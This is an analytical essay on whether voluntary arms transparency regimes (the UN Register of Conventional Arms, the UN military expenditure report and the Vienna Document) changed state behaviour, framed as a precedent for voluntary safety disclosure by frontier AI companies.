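# Did voluntary arms transparency regimes constrain states? The record, and what it implies for frontier AI disclosure

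## What the three reporting regimes ask of states, and what it means to constrain one

Under voluntary arms transparency regimes, governments tell one another about their weapons, military budgets or exercises although no treaty compels them to. These regimes are a type of confidence-building measure, meant to lower rivals' fear of attack, usually by sharing information and without limiting anyone's forces. Three have run long enough to leave a record. States report their yearly imports and exports of major weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991. They report their military spending through the UN Report on Military Expenditures, in use since about 1980. Under the Vienna Document, which dates from 1990, 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America exchange data on their forces, announce exercises and accept inspections. Companies that build the most advanced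 AI models now publish some of their safety rules and test results, often by choice. The arms regimes provide one of the longer records of how disclosure among rivals affects behaviour.

The League of Nations published a statistical yearbook of the trade in arms and munitions from 1925 to 1938. According to *Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf 1993), no one collected official figures on a global scale again until the Register. In between, US government agencies and independent researchers, chiefly the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), tracked the trade. SIPRI published *Arms Watch* as its assessment of the Register's first year.

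### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 gave the Register its political impetus. Iraq had bought much of its arsenal from Western countries and the Soviet Union in deals that were legal at the time, as Siemon Wezeman (2003) recounts in *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, a critical review for SIPRI. A United Nations expert group, which finished its work in July 1991, supplied a rationale. It noted that some excessive build-ups result from misperception or miscalculation by governments that lack information about arms acquisitions. If that is right, better information should remove part of the motive to arm.

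The founding text is resolution 46/36 L, *Transparency in Armaments*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 9 December 1991 by 150 votes to none. Cuba and Iraq abstained, and China did not vote. The Assembly declared its determination "to prevent the excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms", and in the next paragraph reaffirmed the right of states to acquire arms for self-defence. It also called for "due restraint" in the arms trade, particularly where there was tension or conflict. But it set no threshold for an excessive accumulation and gave no body the power to object to a purchase.

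Governments report how many items they imported or exported in seven categories. The 1991 definitions were:

- battle tanks of at least 16.5 tonnes with a main gun of at least 75 mm;
- armoured combat vehicles, which either carry a squad of four or more infantry or mount a weapon of at least 20 mm or an anti-tank missile launcher;
- artillery of 100 mm calibre and above;
- combat aircraft;
- attack helicopters;
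- warships of 850 tonnes or more;
- missiles with a range of at least 25 km, and their launchers.

Wezeman explains that the drafters chose these categories because they thought major weapons were the most useful for aggression, and because such weapons are hard to hide, so an official figure reveals little that is secret. Expert groups have since amended some of the definitions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the Register, now lists armed drones under the aircraft and helicopter headings and also asks states to report transfers of small arms.

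In its return, a state names the other country in each deal but need not name the model. An entry of "twelve combat aircraft" may mean new fighters or worn-out ones, a difference that matters to a neighbour judging a threat. A larger gap is that the Assembly "calls upon" states to report imports and exports but only "invites" them to add what they already hold and what they buy from their own factories. A state with a large arms industry can therefore file a complete return on its transfers while disclosing little about its military strength.

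The reports also cover only past transfers. In February, UNODA used its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), a formal diplomatic note, to ask governments to report their 2025 transfers to the Register (UNROCA) by 31 May 2026. A tank transferred in January 2025 could thus go unreported for almost 17 months without any state missing the deadline. States that traded nothing may file a nil report, or tick a box for a rolling nil report that stays valid for three years. In 2025, 75 states reported.

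Anyone can read the returns in an online database, although the 1991 text opened the Register only to representatives of member states. European governments were already exchanging military data among themselves at the time but did not publish it. Ian Anthony, who then led SIPRI's arms transfers project, wrote in the preface to *Arms Watch* that the reason governments took the "uncharacteristic step" of letting the public in "remains unknown".

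Returns to the Register are checked against each other, not by inspectors. If Italy reports selling ten guns to Nigeria, Nigeria should report buying ten guns from Italy. This can expose a state that stays silent. Saudi Arabia filed nothing for 1992, but Laurance and colleagues could still draw up an import return for it from what its suppliers had declared. The method fails when neither party reports, and it gives muddled results when the two governments disagree about what counts as a transfer or when it took place.

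The drafters knowingly chose a weak form. Wezeman writes that they considered a political commitment and a legally binding regime, but took the voluntary route as the fastest way to start, assuming that the process would grow stronger over time. Two years later, Anthony defended the register against its critics by arguing that the real choice was "between a voluntary, limited register and no register at all".

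### The UN Report on Military Expenditures

The spending return is older, and its founders wanted more from it. Spies's *United Nations efforts to reduce military expenditures* traces it to attempts to cut the budgets of the major powers. Governments that mean to cut together need a way to compare their spending, and the reporting system was meant to provide one. When the UN General Assembly recommended yearly reports in its December 1980 resolution *Reduction of Military Budgets*, it called them "an important first step in the move towards agreed and balanced reductions". It also told a group of experts to work out how to compare spending between countries and how to verify an agreement on cuts.

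There was no agreement on cuts for the spending report to verify. On its *Military Expenditure* page, UNODA says that the proposals for cuts "did not materialize" and that the original goal gave way to transparency and trust between states. The report failed early and completely at its first purpose, but its present purpose is much harder to measure because there are no published annual figures for trust.

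Governments send their figures to UNODA by 30 April each year, on one of four forms:

- The standardized form is a large matrix that sets types of cost against parts of the armed forces.
- The simplified form, which dates from 2002, has the same layout with far fewer boxes. It divides spending among land, naval, air and other forces, and among personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, research and development, and a remainder. A state may fill in only the boxes it likes.
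- The single-figure form asks for one total.
- The nil form is for states without military forces.

A government that finds all four formats unsuitable may send its data in another. Pieter Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues (2022) found in *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report* that no state used the standardized form in full detail in 2020 or 2021. They attributed this to the form's complexity and its poor fit with national accounts.

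The General Assembly recommends a common definition of military expenditure: all the money a state actually spends on the uses and functions of its military forces. Few national budgets contain a line that matches it. Many treasuries have also not closed their books by the 30 April deadline, so a good number of governments report planned spending instead. In the same guide, SIPRI advises officials to report using their own accounting practices, because participation takes priority over comparability. This is sensible advice for raising the number of returns, but it means that two honest returns may measure different things, and that a country's total can change because its accountants changed their method.

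UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) directs readers to a public online database of the returns and counts 66 reports in 2025. Checking the figures is left to readers. UNODA writes on its *Military Expenditures* page that by publishing them, the UN "encourages their verification and analysis". Readers have less to work with here than with the Register, where a buyer and a seller can contradict each other, because only one government knows what it spent on its army. They can compare its return with its own budget, which most states publish anyway. SIPRI found official budgets for 152 of the 168 states whose spending it estimated for 2021.

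### The Vienna Document

The European regime came from a different worry, that an army massing for an exercise might be preparing to attack. It began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of political undertakings between the Cold War blocs. The first measures reached only 250 kilometres into Soviet territory. Talks in Stockholm, which ended in 1986, extended them to the Urals, and the first Vienna Document followed in 1990. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, produced the current version, *Vienna Document 2011* (2011).

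The Vienna Document's measures form a sequence (Arms Control Association, *The Vienna Document*, 2023). By 15 December each year, governments send one another data on the organization, manpower and major weapons of their forces. By 15 November they circulate a calendar of the exercises they plan for the following year. They give separate notice of any military activity above a certain size, and must invite observers to any above a somewhat larger size. Other states may then check this information on the ground. Each year, a state accepts up to three inspections of military activity by a foreign team, and between one and fifteen evaluation visits, which compare the declared data with the actual unit.

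A government that notices unusual military activity may also demand an explanation, then a meeting with the state concerned, then a meeting of all participants. Several states used this procedure in 2021 over the Russian build-up near Ukraine. None of these steps limits the size of an army or forbids an exercise. The rules apply mainly to ground forces and cover ships and aircraft only in cases such as amphibious landings and parachute assaults.

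So the Vienna Document differs from the two UN regimes in almost every feature that might matter. Governments give much of the information in advance, they can send people to look, and they exchange their data with each other and not with the public. Its legal standing is different too. The words "voluntary", "politically binding" and "legally binding" mark three degrees of obligation:

- Reporting to the UN is voluntary. The General Assembly asks, and a government that ignores the request has broken no promise.
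- The Vienna Document is politically binding, as the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) puts it, on all 57 states. Their governments gave their word, and a state that withholds its data owes the others an explanation. It is "voluntary" only in the sense that it is not a treaty.
- A treaty is legally binding. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which was negotiated alongside the first Vienna Document, capped the number of tanks and other heavy weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty imposes a legal duty to report arms transfers, and its members may reuse that report for the Register.

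When Russia permanently stopped applying the Vienna Document in March 2022, the other governments could accuse it of breaking its word but not of violating a treaty.

### Four questions about a reporting regime

To constrain a state, in the sense that matters here, is to bring about a change in its conduct that would not have happened without the regime. Filing a report does not count as such a change. The distinction sounds pedantic, but it is easy to lose, because reports are simple to count and restraint is not. Four questions need separate answers:

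1. Did states report? Counting the returns settles this.
2. Was the report true and complete? Here the evidence is the other party's return, independent data such as SIPRI's, or an inspection.
3. Did conduct change? One compares arms purchases, budgets or exercises before and after reporting began.
4. Did the regime cause the change? This requires a judgement about what governments would have done without it.

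A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the next. Wezeman wrote in 2003 that India was in a serious conflict with Pakistan and reported to the Register every year. Its reported imports were small because, by his account, it made most of its weapons in the seven categories at home, and the Assembly had only invited states to report those. India could have doubled its tank production without harming its reporting record. Even if it had declared every tank from every source, it could have reported the build-up accurately and still carried it out as planned.

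A state can also be constrained without reporting. A government that never files a return might drop a purchase because its supplier would have to declare it. Judged by returns filed, that state would be a failure of the Register, even though it would be one of the few real cases of constraint.

Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. First, states already inclined to behave well are the most likely to join and report, so good conduct among reporters may only reflect who signed up. Second, the Register and the Vienna Document both arrived as the Cold War ended, when governments had other reasons to buy fewer weapons. By the mid-1980s, arms transfers had reached their highest level since 1950, but Anthony wrote in *Arms Watch* that there was little trade in major weapons in 1992. The first returns, which covered that year, were not due until 30 April 1993, so published returns cannot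 have caused the decline.

### Two views, and the facts that divide them

One view is that reporting records governments' decisions without changing them, and mostly discloses what others already know. Wezeman took this view after the Register's first ten years, arguing that it had achieved few of its practical goals and that most of its data were available elsewhere, often in more detail. He did credit it with some success in getting states to accept that arms transfers should be open.

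The rival view is that reporting reassures governments, because one that can see its neighbour's purchases has less reason to assume the worst, and that officials who report every year come to treat openness as normal. In its account of the Register, UNODA credits transparency with encouraging restraint, slowing build-ups and giving early warning.

Part of this disagreement is about which standard to judge the regimes by. Defenders may say the regimes were meant to build trust, so nobody should expect budgets to fall. That is fair for the Vienna Document, which never aimed to shrink armies, but less so for the two UN regimes, whose founders wrote restraint or reductions into the resolutions.

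Reassurance requires that the reports contain something rivals did not know, and the early evidence on this is mixed. Laurance and colleagues found that the first returns revealed Chinese artillery sales to Iran and Romanian armour going to Moldova, while much of the rest confirmed what researchers already had on file. Reassurance also requires the states that others fear most to report, and to do so truthfully. Then someone has to use the information, for instance by raising a worrying purchase with the buyer; UNODA calls publication of the spending figures "only the first step". Finally, if the defenders are right, arms purchases, budgets or exercises should have changed more in participating states than in similar states that did not take part, or officials should be able to point to plans they altered because they would have had to declare them.

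## The view that reporting records decisions and does not change them

Siemon Wezeman was among the first outsiders to read the returns to the Register, in the UN's files in 1993. Ten years later he compared the Register's record with the goals in its founding resolution and concluded that it had met few of them. He found that nobody could identify an arms build-up from the returns, let alone stop one. Nor, in his view, had the Register helped to reduce arms transfers, curb the illicit trade or lighten the military burden on national economies. He judged that it had done worse than most of the arms control measures that governments launched or revived after the 1991 Gulf War, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

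UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan took the opposite view in August 2003, the month Wezeman's paper appeared. He wrote in the foreword to a UN expert report that the Register discourages destabilizing accumulations of arms. That would require someone to recognise such an accumulation in the returns and then act on it, and Wezeman argues that neither was possible.

### What the returns leave out

A return shows the weapons a state imports but not those it takes out of service. In the early 1990s Greece reported importing 897 tanks and Turkey 966, the largest tank transfers of the Register's first decade. *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces, shows the Greek tank fleet shrinking from 1,879 in 1991 to 1,735 in 1996. Turkey's fleet grew from 3,783 to 4,280, about half the increase that its returns suggested. A reader who saw only the imports might have mistaken them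 for an arms race between two old rivals. Returns show the change in a fleet's size only if they include inventories, which are optional.

The same goes for weapons that states build at home. Wezeman lists China, India, Iran, Israel and South Korea, all in regions of tension, as countries that make many or most of their own arms. The returns also give little information about the quality of weapons. Of the 192 imports and exports that states reported for 2001, he identified at least 85 as second-hand equipment, but governments had marked only one entry as used and two as new.

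Fuller data would not have settled the matter, because there is no agreed definition of an excessive accumulation of arms. During the 1980s Iraq's suppliers and neighbours saw its growing arsenal as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid for some of the shipments, so even a complete register in 1985 would have shown Kuwait's government weapons that it was helping to buy.

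There was also no follow-up, except that UN staff asked states to correct obvious slips, such as an item in the wrong category. The norm of openness, the one success Wezeman credited to the Register, has not kept states reporting. By the end of August 2022 only 40 states had reported their 2021 transfers, compared with more than 120 twenty years earlier, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The count was 75 in 2025.

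### Good compliance with shallow commitments

A defender could accept all of this and still argue that a better register would work. Wezeman partly agreed, and wanted the Register either made much broader or replaced by regional ones. Some political scientists have a more discouraging explanation, that states accept such arrangements because the arrangements are weak.

In the early 1990s a group of scholars found that states keep most of their treaty commitments although violations are rarely punished. They concluded that punishment matters little, and that clearer rules, help for overstretched administrations and more transparency would be enough to secure compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in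 her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 per cent, and in a district that has cut nothing. The counts are about equal, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

States choose which treaties to sign, and some treaties demand more than others. Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter it. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. High compliance without punishment may therefore mean only that states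 have signed shallow treaties.

Several famous arms treaties look shallow by this measure. SALT II, the US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of warheads and bombs to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides had planned. Downs and colleagues admit that the treaties from the end of the Cold War went deeper, but they doubt how much the treaties contributed, because the Soviet Union, which would otherwise have kept those weapons, was collapsing.

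Their argument concerns treaties that require reductions, but it applies more strongly to reporting. The UN regimes require no cuts, so they have no depth where weapons are concerned. They have more depth if disclosure itself counts, since publishing anything is a large change for a secretive government. But secretive governments tended not to take part. As of 2003, most countries in the Middle East had never reported.

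### The selection effect

Suppose that 40 of 100 states would limit their arms purchases whatever the UN did. They have little to hide, so 36 of them report. The other 60 buy as much as they can, and only 6 of them report.

| | Report | Do not report | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Not restrained | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| Share restrained | 86% | 7% | 40% |

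In this example, reporting states are about twelve times as likely as the others to be restrained, even though reporting has changed no state's behavior. If the register were abolished, or if the other 58 states began to report, 40 states would still be restrained. But the same table would result if only 10 states were restrained by inclination and reporting had led another 30 to restrain themselves. Someone who knows only which states report and how they behave cannot tell which explanation is right.

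*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) examines whether a treaty changes what states do or mainly attracts states that would have complied anyway. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent, which makes the treaty look very effective.

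But many signatories had lifted their restrictions before they signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 per cent about four years ahead of signature. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had lifted most of their restrictions. Von Stein then built a statistical model to account for traits that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics, which might lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions. This adjustment removed between 31 and 95 per cent of the treaty's apparent effect. In their first year without restrictions, signatories were still 13 percentage points less likely to impose them, but after that the effect was close to zero. She concluded that the treaty mostly screened for countries that would have complied anyway.

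Something similar seems to happen with the Register. Carneiro (2008), in *From the United Nations Arms Register to an Arms Trade Treaty*, counted returns for the fifteen years from 1992 to 2006. Established democracies filed an average of 12.8, partly free countries 9.9 and non-democracies 5.7. Democratic governments already answer to parliaments and newspapers for their arms deals, so filing another form adds little to their burden. She also describes some reporting states as "false positives", including Russia and Ukraine, which she thinks report because it is good for their arms business. She infers this from their position as large exporters and cites no official who admits it.

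If she is right, the Register is also a poor screen. Investors could learn something from a country's Article VIII membership because the country had to open up its payments before joining. But a government only has to send in a form to appear on the list of reporting states.

### Why states disclose what is safe to disclose

Carneiro also looks at the Register through *The Limits of International Law* (2005), in which the lawyers Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that states comply with international rules only when it suits them. They distinguish coordination problems, where states want the same thing and need only agree on a method, from cooperation problems, where each state does best if the others keep the rules and it does not. The Register's common categories, form and deadline solve the coordination problem but not the cooperation problem. A government would rather see its neighbours'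 arms deals than publish its own, and if all governments reason this way, few will report anything that matters. Goldsmith and Posner think two states that deal with each other repeatedly can overcome this problem because each can retaliate, but this does not apply to a group of nearly 200. On their logic, even a binding treaty would not have removed the temptation, so one would expect governments to settle for a voluntary register. Carneiro is less pessimistic and thinks the Register has made the arms trade slightly more transparent.

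There is a more specific reason for governments to hold back: information that reassures a rival can also help it to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal in which one state promises not to arm and another watches it. In each round the first state can cheat by paying a cost *k* for a secret attempt at new weapons, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the promise holds when

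[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two sides save by not arming or fighting, which is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for good behaviour. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than after being caught. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the reward stops if the attempt succeeds and becomes visible, or fails and is detected. The right side is the expected gain.

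With the invented values λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 2, cheating brings an expected gain of 6 and an expected loss of 2 + 8τ, so the monitor must detect at least half of all failed attempts to deter cheating. If access good enough to detect more than 40 per cent would also show the monitor where the other side's defences are weak, and tempt it to strike, then no level of access makes the deal both transparent enough and secure enough. Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

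Their evidence comes from inspections and negotiated limits. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed that the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

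The model treats voluntary reporting as a milder form of openness that carries a milder form of the same risk, because rivals may infer things a report does not state. For example, if a country reports buying tanks every year except one, its neighbours can draw conclusions about that year. So a government will readily report what its rivals can already see and withhold whatever would change their plans. This fits the design of the Register, which covers large, visible weapons and leaves inventories optional. But Wezeman offers a competing explanation for why the Register never grew, which is that the main obstacle was a dispute over weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states wanted to include and Western states did not.

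Satellites and artificial intelligence ought to make agreements easier to check, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that they may also make the checking more useful for espionage. Some of the roughly 225 arms control agreements since 1713 rely on little more than self-reporting. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that states on fairly good terms adopt it as a low-effort hedge when politics in the other country becomes unpredictable, while states that expect to be cheated either demand intrusive monitoring or sign nothing. If she is right, self-reporting tends to appear where the danger is already low.

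### Whether reporting can mislead

A harsher version of the sceptical view holds that reporting does harm, because it gives states credit for openness while they hide what matters. The United States reported to the Register every year, but until 2002 it left out most of the weapons it leased or lent, on the ground that ownership had not changed. As a result, its reports omitted most of the warships it transferred abroad. Wezeman also notes that Saudi Arabia voted to create the Register but never filed a return, so it could endorse the principle without disclosing anything. Critics have also doubted the founders' motives. IDSA's *The Inadequacies of the UN Arms Register*, from an Indian defence institute, describes a perception that the Register began as a strategic move against arms suppliers in the former Warsaw Pact.

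False declarations date back at least to the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, when Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20 per cent larger than announced. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew of or suspected. They conclude that transparency matters mainly through the reaction it provokes.

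There is little evidence that the reporting regimes actually deceived anyone. Nobody cited here names a government that became less cautious because of a misleading return. The claim of deception is also hard to reconcile with the sceptics' other complaint, that most of the data were available elsewhere. If a rival's intelligence service already knows about the leased warships, their absence from a UN database will not fool it. The people most likely to be misled are legislators, journalists and officials in small states, who have fewer other sources to check the returns against.

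### The reply, and what would refute the sceptics

Von Stein set out to correct an estimate from a 2000 article by Beth Simmons. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in the same issue of the journal, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accept that treaties screen states, but argue that treaties can also constrain them. A government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis it did not foresee, and will then try harder to keep its word because it has staked its reputation. They also argue that if a government reforms before signing because it intends to sign, the treaty caused the reform.

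Arms transfers had fallen before the first returns, but governments had known since December 1991 that the UN would ask them to declare their 1992 deliveries. Anticipation of reporting probably explains only a small part of the fall, because deliveries often follow from contracts signed years earlier.

Simmons and Hopkins raise serious statistical objections to von Stein's model. It included a variable that identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes its estimates unreliable. Much of the fall in the estimated effect also came from the way she controlled for time. When Simmons and Hopkins added similar time controls to the original model, without correcting for selection, the estimated effect was 12.4 points, almost the same as the 12.9 points from von Stein's model for the same group of countries.

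They then matched signatories with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and were similar in other ways, including trade membership, openness to capital and level of democracy. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). The effect is sizeable but very uncertain, and they could find matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences between the two groups, which was von Stein's original worry.

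So the selection effect alone does not show that reporting leaves states' decisions unchanged. But this reply to the sceptics depends on reputation, so it applies more strongly to the politically binding Vienna Document than to the two voluntary UN regimes.

Evidence against the sceptics could come from states that join or leave for reasons that have little to do with how many weapons they want. In the early 2000s EU governments and others pressed African governments to report, and a few more did. China stopped reporting after 1996, officially because the United States had listed deliveries to Taiwan in its own return. If the African newcomers had then bought fewer arms than similar neighbours, or if China's purchases had jumped once it stopped declaring them, it would be hard to explain the difference by saying that restrained states are the ones that choose to report. Neither test is conclusive,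 because many African states buy so few major weapons that any effect would be hard to see, and China's purchases depended on much else.

The other way to refute the sceptics is to find governments that changed a decision and gave the regime as their reason. Wezeman records one case, from 2001, when the Netherlands refused to let Egypt have ammunition cartridge links and cited Egypt's failure to report to the Register. The Dutch had tried to interest the rest of the EU in this practice, without much success. The case makes it hard to maintain that the Register never affected any decision, but it does not show that openness leads to restraint, because the Register does not cover cartridge links and the Netherlands was penalising a failure to report. Sceptics can still claim that such cases are too rare and too small to matter, and refuting that would take a series of cases involving tanks,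 aircraft or warships.

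## The view that reporting reassures rivals and builds habits of openness

Defenders of reporting expect it to calm neighbours' fears and, over the years, to build the offices, expectations and laws that make it hard to go back to secrecy. These effects are less visible than a refused sale, so defenders would not expect to find many cases like the Dutch one, in which a government refused a sale and gave the Register as its reason.

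### How a believed report can slow an arms race

A government that buys tanks for defence usually cannot prove that it will never attack with them. Its neighbour sees the tanks and buys some too, which the first government takes as a sign of hostility. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes another feel less safe, even when neither wants a war. Uncertainty about the other side's strength makes it worse. Planners lean towards the worst case because underestimating an enemy may lose a war, while overestimating one only wastes money.

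Even George Downs and David Rocke, who later argued that states keep their treaties mainly because the treaties require little, wrote in the 1980s with Randolph Siverson that poor intelligence can start an arms race that perfect information would have prevented. Lindley (2006) quotes them in *Promoting Peace with Information* to support the idea that openness reduces unwarranted fears.

Suppose two countries, North and South, each have 1,200 tanks and want only to match the other. South's intelligence service estimates that North has between 1,000 and 1,600, so South plans against 1,600 and buys 400 tanks. North's highest estimate of South's new total is also a third too high, so North plans against about 2,130, and South responds in turn. If both countries instead published their numbers each year, and each trusted the other's figure to within about 4 per cent, South would plan against 1,250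 and buy only 50.

| | No reports | Believed reports |
|---|---|---|
| South builds up to | 1,600 | 1,250 |
| North responds with | 2,133 | 1,302 |
| South responds with | 2,844 | 1,356 |
| Total for both countries | 4,977 | 2,658 |

In this example, the two countries start with 2,400 tanks between them. Reports cut the number of tanks they add from about 2,580 to about 260, but do not end the race.

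None of this happens if South does not believe the report. A North with 1,600 tanks and plans to invade would also want South to think it had 1,200. If South expects North to declare 1,200 whatever it owns, South learns nothing from the declaration and buys 400 tanks as before.

Partial trust may not help either. Say South at first thinks North is equally likely to have 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 or 1,600, and that only a North with 1,600 would lie. Let *q* be the chance that such a North would declare 1,200. If North declares 1,200, the chance that it has 1,600 is *q*/(1 + *q*). That chance is below 5 per cent only if *q* is less than one in 19. If *q* is one half, the chance rises from a quarter to a third. So a declaration from a distrusted rival can make the worst case look more likely.

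A second source of information lowers *q*. The Register asks both buyers and sellers to report transfers, so an importer that hides tanks must hope that the seller hides them too. But nobody files a matching return for the tanks that a country already has or builds for itself. According to *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (Chalmers and Greene 1999), a review of the Register's first six years, only 32 states had declared their holdings for 1997. The Vienna Document, under which states exchange figures and accept inspections, comes closer to the example.

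For reporting to reassure a rival, the truth must also be reassuring. If North has 1,600 tanks and says so, it confirms South's fears. If a government has underestimated its neighbour, an honest report from that neighbour should lead it to buy more weapons. Lindley's example is India, which misjudged China's intentions and capabilities before the Chinese attack of 1962. Better information might have prevented that war, but probably by leading India to build a stronger army. The theory predicts fewer arms only where governments overestimate each other.

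### Where information has calmed fears

The favourite historical case of this view's defenders is the so-called bomber and missile gaps of the Cold War. The United States vastly overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, which worsened the nuclear arms race. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argues that reconnaissance satellites later helped to prevent such panics. But the United States took those pictures itself and did not have to trust Moscow, so the case supports the idea that information calms fears, but not that a rival's own report does.

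Lindley tested the idea on the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage crises after Napoleon's defeat, and on four UN peacekeeping operations. The results varied widely. Before Cambodia's first UN-run election, rumours spread that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal how people voted. UN broadcasts ended the rumours, and turnout reached 90 per cent. On the Golan Heights, UN inspectors could add little because Israel and Syria already knew a good deal about each other from their own intelligence. In Cyprus, peacekeepers had to judge whether soldiers were repairing a fortification, which was allowed, or improving it, which was not. Each side was sometimes too suspicious for any UN report to calm it.

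He concludes that information works best in a "Goldilocks zone", where there is some unwarranted fear to correct, not so much mistrust that nobody listens, and few competing sources. Overall, he finds that openness was moderately helpful and rarely harmful. But none of these cases is a regime in which governments report on their own weapons, so they are indirect evidence about the Register.

By Lindley's reasoning, the Register should help most in regions where governments have weak intelligence services and only moderate distrust of one another, which may describe parts of Africa. Returns for 1997 showed that South Africa had sent 18 armoured carriers to Congo and Canada had sent 13 fighters to Botswana, which neighbouring governments may not have known. But only nine of the 48 states in sub-Saharan Africa reported that year, and Congo and Botswana were not among them. Their neighbours could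 learn of these deals only from the sellers' returns, which were useful as a warning but did not show that the buyers had nothing to hide.

Some governments reject this view. The UN convenes a group of government experts every few years to review the Register, and the 1997 group could not agree to give holdings and domestic production the same status as transfers. Kervers, who served on the group, recalls in *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (1998) that the opponents, mainly from nuclear powers outside the West and the Non-Aligned Movement, feared for their national security and doubted that openness builds confidence at all. Kervers thinks Europe's experience should persuade them. But Europe's openness came as the Cold War was ending, and may have been as much a result of growing trust as a cause of it.

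### When openness makes a crisis worse

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord dispute the assumption that more information calms rivals. Their 1999 study, summarized in Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, examined seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four led to war. Finel and Lord found that openness had made several of the crises worse.

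Before the Six-Day War of 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's politics through its press, which dwelt on belligerent statements and divisions in Israeli opinion. Nasser assumed that he could safely draw out the crisis for political gain. He had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over the Upper Nile, while newspapers in both countries emphasized threats and played down conciliatory remarks. Secret exchanges and France's willingness to accept a humiliating defeat averted war.

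One of Lindley's own cases supports the same conclusion. When Henry Kissinger mediated between Israel and Syria after the 1973 war, he withheld some of what they told him because he feared each side's opening demands would make the other walk away.

A report to the Register is a very different kind of openness from a free press during a crisis, because it is one official number, published months after the event, and contains no threats. But newspapers can use a number to alarm readers, and the Greek and Turkish tank imports would have been easy to use this way. This is a problem for the defenders, who also count on the press to use the figures. Finel and Lord believe that transparency may be good on balance, and their findings are a better argument for reporting in quiet years than for not reporting.

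### What ministries and parliaments gain from an annual count

Defenders also argue that reporting improves governments' own record-keeping. When the first returns fell due in 1993, many states did not know what they had traded. Chalmers and Greene (1994) found that even countries with well-developed export controls typically had no system for counting the major weapons that crossed their borders each year. Licensing records were of little help because exporters often ship less than a licence allows, and a licence may last several years. Nigeria replied that a fire had destroyed its records. By 1999, Chalmers and Greene reported, the annual request had led many governments to set up or improve systems for monitoring arms transfers. They call such monitoring a key condition for restraint, which is reasonable, since a ministry that does not know how many tanks it has exported cannot enforce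 a limit on them.

The returns for 1997 contain an example of this habit of openness. South Africa reported selling two Impala combat aircraft to Cameroon, but Cameroon reported buying six. South Africa checked its files, found it had made a mistake and sent the UN a correction.

This fits the theory of lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, leading figures in the school that Downs and colleagues criticised. They argue that governments that break a commitment usually lack clear rules, staff or money, and need help rather than punishment. The experts who reviewed the Register in 2022 partly agreed. In *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022) write that the group's reasons for the fall in reporting included a lack of dedicated staff and the burden of filing several reports.

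There has been a small test of this. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty may reuse their treaty report for the Register, which takes almost no effort, and 18 states chose to for 2021. Eleven of them seemed to have reported to the Register already, so Holtom and colleagues expected a useful rise in the number of reporting states, from 40 to 47.

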